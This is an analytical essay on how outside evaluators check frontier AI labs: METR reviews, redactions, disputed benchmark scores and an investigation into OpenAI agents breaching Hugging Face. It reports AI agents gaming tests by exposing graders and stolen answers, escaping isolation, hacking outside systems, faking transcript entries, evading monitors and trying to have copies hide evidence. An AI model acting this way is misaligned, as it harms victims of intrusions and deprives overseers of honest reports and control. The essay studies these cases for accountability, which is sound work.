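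Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

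METR could test the models' abilities with its own tasks, but on other matters it depended on what the companies told it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its evidence that people could usefully monitor the models' reasoning included information about the models' internal design and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator cannot tell from the text of a chain of thought alone whether training made it misleading. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025 shows that a company can be wrong about this without meaning to deceive. The companies also reported some incidents of misbehaviour privately, and METR could assess only the ones it heard about.

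In a redaction statement at the start of the public report, METR says the companies removed nothing that mattered to its verdict, except where the report points this out. METR admits that judging what was important was subjective, and that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers can take the statement as METR's assurance that the missing material would not have changed the verdict, but the amount removed could still be large.

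The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice only, and made minor edits after they commented. But any company could have withdrawn from the project without public notice before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to do so.

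METR says it needs good working relations with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These admissions run against METR's interests, which makes them credible. They also mean the report is better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company carries the most risk.

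### Evidence that never reaches the reviewer

How much reviewers can correct depends on what other evidence they can compare with the developer's account. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering that a reported fact is wrong.

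METR's reviewers also had extensive internal data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

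Redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of that acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. The public therefore learned that Anthropic's report erred on the low side, but had limited means of judging by how much.

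Outside reviewers cannot correct a report using evidence that nobody has found. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in February and March, Anthropic could have sincerely attested that it knew of no such incident.

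The incident might not have changed METR's verdict, since the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a report on harmful autonomous behaviour should discuss such events. Anthropic found the incident because it was gathering raw records for an outsider, which suggests that requests for records can turn up problems that questions about a finished report would miss.

METR had already identified this weakness in 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a report of finding none would be more convincing. In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, up from 10%. If Anthropic chose the monitored sessions at random, a single session of serious misbehaviour had a 90% chance of going unmonitored, and a reviewer could have read every internal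 document without learning of it.

The best protection against deliberate withholding is an employee willing to contradict the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports METR's October 2026 proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on reviewers' access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given METR employee-like access, which lets evaluators look for some records themselves.

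## Testing from outside: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and disputed benchmark scores

Few outside evaluators have had the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026. Most use an API, which lets them send text to a model remotely, and judge its replies. They can still measure abilities, catch misbehaviour and check a developer's published scores, but their results depend heavily on how they set up the test.

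### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI sent a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to the questionnaire from METR's earlier risk report on four companies.

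METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes about half the time. METR times skilled people on software tasks of different lengths, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. A horizon of 11 hours therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, however long the model takes.

The method did not work well for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

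| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluators discard the four runs with cheating. Depending on which rule they use, the evaluators could therefore estimate a horizon below ten hours or well above it from the same ten runs.

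Each rule also has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours was far above what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

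The evidence that the model cheats is stronger than the evidence for its time horizon, but how often it cheats is less certain. METR pointed out that the wording of its own prompts and tasks may affect the rate.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The trend is public, so readers can judge it themselves, but METR got the scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

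METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report such behaviour would probably also catch worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is a fair inference for a model that misbehaves openly, but the same monitoring could miss a model that hides its misbehaviour carefully. METR acknowledged that it may become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

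### OpenAI's power over publication

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was meant to protect confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions, and it was free to publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. These may have included the conclusion about self-improvement, which drew on scores from OpenAI. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

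OpenAI had published extracts from its contracts with outside testers the year before. One requires a tester to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" and classes the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval, but not results from versions that OpenAI never released. Together these terms give OpenAI the most control over findings that nobody else could reproduce, because the only checks testers may publish without approval are ones that anyone could make after release.

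OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews outside testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is the more delicate of the two, because a dispute about accuracy can easily become one about interpretation. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result, but a tester may still hope for another contract.

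### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A tester who needs no contract has more freedom, but their score can still be very different from the developer's. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, a model must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games by playing them. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

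On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps off the internet. The same model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

The difference was in what Astra could remember. With the standard harness, the only reasoning a model carries forward is what it writes in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks earlier, explains how this held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and a list of past moves. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves from the list. OpenAI's alternative kept the private reasoning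 and summarised old material instead of deleting it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The 96.7% score came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With the memory features on, reducing the effort apparently lowered Astra's score much less than removing those features did.

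OpenAI had reasonable grounds for objecting to the standard harness. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products provide that access. The memory features are documented, and any programmer can use them. But a test that runs each model in its own developer's software compares the software as well as the models. It is also harder to inspect, because the tester cannot see the reasoning that Astra carries forward in this set-up.

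The 62.7% figure is therefore better for comparing Astra with other models, because ARC Prize gives every model the same standard harness. The 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features. It is also the better guide to danger, since people who misuse a model will not choose software without memory features.

Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The proper comparison uses the standard harness for both models, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8%, judging by its results on the public games.

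OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra had saturated the benchmark, leaving almost no room for a higher score. This is true of the result with its own memory features. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a press briefing, saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize called Astra a step change and found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but did not claim that it was AGI. Most work outside a benchmark lacks the fixed rules and clear goals of these games.

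A near-perfect score also may not distinguish Astra from other models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Nvidia didn't develop Claude, so a skilled outsider can sometimes get much better results from a model than a standard test does.

### Scores that changed after launch

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, checked OpenAI's launch claims by comparing archived copies of the company's announcement rather than testing the model. She found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it invents facts, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy, and that it was considering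 restoring the old score.

On the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra stayed at 97.6%. These percentages are less precise than they look, because this part has only 43 problems, two of them public, and the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of the other 41. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34, while Astra stayed at 40.

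OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. This accounts for small changes better than for a ten-point drop in a competitor's score, especially as scores for rivals' models usually come from published leaderboards. Some changes did favour Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, did not find late changes surprising, because companies are often still adjusting the model version and test settings just before a launch. He wanted companies to state what they had changed whenever they revised a score.

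Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said companies might rerun tests under different conditions until they get a better number. They also found that Astra's system card did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but this test was internal, so they could not determine which of OpenAI's figures was right.

### FrontierMath and o3

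There had been an earlier dispute about FrontierMath, over who owned the questions. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, describing it as a set of new and very difficult problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when other leading models solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after OpenAI's announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

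Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which followed in January 2025, set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them never learned this.

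Fortune (2025) reported that a contractor made the complaint public in a post on the forum LessWrong, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, then apologised. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

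A withheld set can expose cheating because a model that has memorised solutions will do much better on the problems its developer could see. But a set of only 50 withheld problems can reliably reveal only large differences. If a model's true success rate is about 25% on both sets, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on 250 visible problems and 50 withheld ones.

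OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test, less than half of the announced score. A TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The announced score came from what OpenAI's Mark Chen, quoted by Candid.Technology, had called "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had much more computing power to work on each problem. The released model was also a different version, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize, too, found it significantly weaker than the one it had tested in December.

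OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for a model that customers never received. The released model's low score also suggests that it had not memorised most of the solutions, because it would then have scored far more than 10%. OpenAI could still have used the problems in subtler ways, such as choosing between versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check this.

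In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338, so scores from before June 2026 are not comparable with later ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Astra scored 40 out of 41 on the hardest tier, which can no longer separate the best models. The errors show that an independent test can also be wrong, and that the funding dispute drew attention to only one of FrontierMath's faults.

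### Rivals as testers

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of outside testing, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Few independent organisations are as skilled at this work. Each company also had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, whereas an invited tester may have a reason to overlook them.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as helping with crimes, flattering users and resisting human control. One of its own models played the user in long simulated conversations, and another scored the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help with tasks such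 as planning attacks on sporting events, usually after only a simple, direct request.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

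Both companies publicly praised a competitor's models, which makes the praise fairly credible. Their criticism needs a little more care, since each stood to gain from it. But each knew the other was about to publish results on its models in return, which may have discouraged both exaggeration and bluntness. They exchanged findings before publishing them to avoid major misunderstandings.

Each company's skill at testing its own models carried over only partly to the other's. Anthropic could not include OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface the model required. OpenAI's automated grader made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for these in one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3. People had discovered some of OpenAI's attacks by trying to break OpenAI's models. Replaying those attacks against Claude could show whether it shared the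 same weaknesses, but was less likely to reveal weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons for reasons like these.

The exercise also had the usual limits of outside access. Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that required a model's private reasoning, and the models they tested were already public. By the time the results appeared in August, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

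### How often reported scores hold up

Disputes like the one over o3 attract attention because the gaps are large, so they are a poor guide to how often developers exaggerate. Epoch AI compared scores more systematically on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own result with the published score. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

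Seven of the published scores came from the developers (Mistral's came from another evaluator). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher across all seven. This could easily be chance. With so few questions, Epoch AI could have detected a single developer's exaggeration only if it exceeded about four to six points.

The comparison is good evidence that these companies did not grossly inflate their scores on this test. It is weaker evidence about their reporting in general, because GPQA Diamond is public and cheap to run, so a developer that exaggerated its score would expect someone to notice. Meta's GPQA score, for example, was close to Epoch AI's, but the company admitted in April 2025 to promoting other benchmark scores from a version of a model that developers could not use, as BusinessGhana reported.

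Larger gaps can have innocent causes too. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings but could not identify which ones, because companies often don't publish their settings.

Outside testers also make mistakes, and these usually lower the score. Another Epoch AI article describes model-hosting services that return empty or incomplete answers, which a careless tester would count as failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The article recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading commercial product to find out what the best ones can do. ARC Prize now reports two scores in a similar way.

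When an independent score is lower than the developer's, readers should check whether both tests used the same version, settings and computing budget before concluding that the developer exaggerated. Broader independent tests can also show that a true claim is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, but at launch it scored 67 on a coding index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5.1 scored 70, according to The Next Web.

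### Beyond the reach of an API

Outside testers sometimes examine a version of a model that differs from the one on sale. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent six hours looking for ways around the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Testing before release was useful because it led to a repair, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the repair worked.

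Outsiders have even less access to versions that a company never releases. ARC Prize tested the December 2024 version of o3 because OpenAI invited it to. Other researchers could study only the weaker model that went on sale four months later. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and its staff may give the model wider permissions than any customer would.

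Outside testers also learn almost nothing about a model's training from an API. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, but testers could not confirm this by reading the chain of thought. Training history matters more if a model recognises tests, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

Internal use of a model leaves records that could help evaluators, such as logs of staff requests and monitoring alerts, but METR knew only of the incidents OpenAI chose to share. It concluded that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to internal systems for that, which is a large part of the case for placing them inside the company.

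## Investigating an incident from inside: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reported that the two documents were 37 and 91 pages long.

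The two accounts are not fully independent, because both draw on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also read the investigators' drafts and used their work in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. By Goldman's reasoning, OpenAI's report adds little evidence where it repeats the investigators' findings. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI is stronger evidence, because they examined raw records that could have exposed a mistake.

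### Three visits

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. Staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later analysis showed that these transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. A random 30% would have been enough to estimate most proportions, but this selection probably exaggerates how much of the agents' effort went into the attack.

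The investigators listed the data they would need for a complete picture. OpenAI first chose to publish sooner with less data, then invited them back twice in August. For the last visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and could attribute 99 of them to an agent in the set.

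The extra visits added detail and also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts.

Throughout, the investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves and had to ask staff for datasets. They also could not query the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the test with solvable tasks or stricter instructions to see whether the agents would have behaved differently.

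### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and there were about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages.

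Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but wrote that they had to defer to the analysis agents "to a substantial extent in practice". They described such agents as often unreliable, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make that agent's conduct seem more innocent or impressive than it was. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators had to consider whether it might lie about what it read. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have caught them.

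An early search for deception missed the faked transcript entries, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A search that overlooks something so common could easily miss something that happened only once or twice. The investigators thought a human reader with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have read so much in six days.

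### The two accounts compared

| Question | OpenAI | Outside investigators | Effect on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No total | About 1,200 used the main message board; about 700 joined the attack | Added |
| Which models? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% and 5% | Confirmed |
| What were the agents after? | Solutions to their tasks | Mainly information about how the test was scored | Corrected |
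| Did they falsify records? | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | Faked entries in at least 96 transcripts | Added, and possibly contradicted |
| Did they hide from people? | Little evidence | Rare and weak signs | Confirmed, with low confidence |
| What did staff notice, and when? | Several signs from late May onwards | Outside the agreed questions | Mostly unchecked |

The number of agents surprised the public most. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two were responsible. The figure of 1,200 is more reliable than the figure of 700, because it comes from a text search that anyone with the records could repeat. The figure of 700 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents were attacking. It could be off by quite a lot, but probably not by enough to reduce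 hundreds of agents to a few.

OpenAI reported that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face can compare those figures with its own records.

### Answers or the scorer

Before August, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. OpenAI kept to this explanation in its technical report.

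The investigators found that most of the agents on the board could already produce correct answers. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated them. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, no such scorer was in use, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

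This sequence supports the correction well, because it appears in the agents' own messages and explains why stolen answers would have been of little use to them. It is less certain how many agents had each motive. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Nearly all showed some interest in both. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the second group, the two motives would be about equally common.

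Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but the same file might hold both answers and clues about scoring. Determining whether the agents wanted the answers or a way to deceive the grader required their written reasoning, which only OpenAI had. The motive also affects the remedy, because better protection of the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the grader.

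OpenAI and the investigators agree on what started the behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The benchmark's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into by the required method. An agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

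### Altered records

The accounts are hardest to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had seen attempts to manipulate records of the agents' commands, but that none had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another, or in which the recorded result was false. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use different logs from those OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI does not say whether they do.

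All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Faking an entry also required preparations that remained visible in the transcript, so a careful reader can look for them. But an agent that faked entries on a larger scale might have hidden them better. The investigators found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry, though many had wanted to.

Both accounts report few signs that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks. In the clearest examples, agents put misleading labels on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. The investigators may have missed other signs, because the same kind of search had already missed the faked entries. They said they could not rule out stronger cases.

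### What OpenAI knew

The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the public has mainly the company's own account of what its staff knew. By that account, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, restricted access to it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents set up a new board the next day.

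Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The admissions are credible because they are specific and embarrassing. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detection did not know about the board in early July, or grasp its significance. This claim needs more caution because it protects those leaders. Investigators could test it using internal messages and staff interviews. OpenAI's report also leaves out a warning about poor monitoring that two employees had given executives months earlier, according to House Democrats.

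The investigators could confirm a little of this history. At their request, OpenAI supplied a transcript from 26 June in which an agent discovers a message board. The transcript proves that the evidence existed by then, but not that anyone had read it.

Hugging Face provides a better check on how OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, because this part of the story does not depend only on OpenAI's records. Willison's (2026) blog post on OpenAI's August conference presentation, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI adds that Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

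OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the system would catch future incidents, since engineers who know how an attack unfolded can design a monitor to catch it. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

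### METR's proposal as a yardstick

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally do this work, or at least review it. Investigators would ask what motives led to the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR also set out what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

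Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry closely match METR's proposal. They cover the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and cooperation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the incident.

The inquiry did not cover three other topics in the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These topics bear most directly on how likely another incident is. The second would have been hard to study without being able to run the research model.

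OpenAI's own report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for copying hidden answers and for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. It also found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. These admissions are plausible and unflattering, but no outsider checked them, and OpenAI redacted some details of the research model's training from the investigators' report.

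The investigators eventually got fairly good access. They read the agents' raw reasoning, obtained nearly complete records and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could give a general description of the terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. OpenAI's comments also led them to change some of the report's emphasis and tone, and such changes leave no visible gap. They acknowledge that their wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

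METR says that, as usual, it took no payment. It did receive valuable computing credits, but the investigators used them for the analysis. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it hardly depends on gifts of that size. Its need for future access matters more than the credits do.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026 METR and Anthropic agreed on a parallel inquiry into incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic had already discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

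As of late November, METR's list of publications included no report from the Anthropic inquiry, only its two separate reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The inquiry has already taken longer than the OpenAI investigation, which took four weeks from agreement to publication. The delay is only weak evidence of a problem, since the OpenAI investigators made some of their most important discoveries after their planned end date.

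## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators a longer stay and wider access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his offer on 12 September in an essay calling for slower AI development. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman answered the same day that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Days later OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

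An embedded evaluator can do only what the contract allows, while an employee can open training records, read colleagues' messages and ask whoever ran an experiment what went wrong. The contracts that followed the two pledges differ considerably.

### What evaluators gain by moving in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for embedding evaluators. Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as it does.

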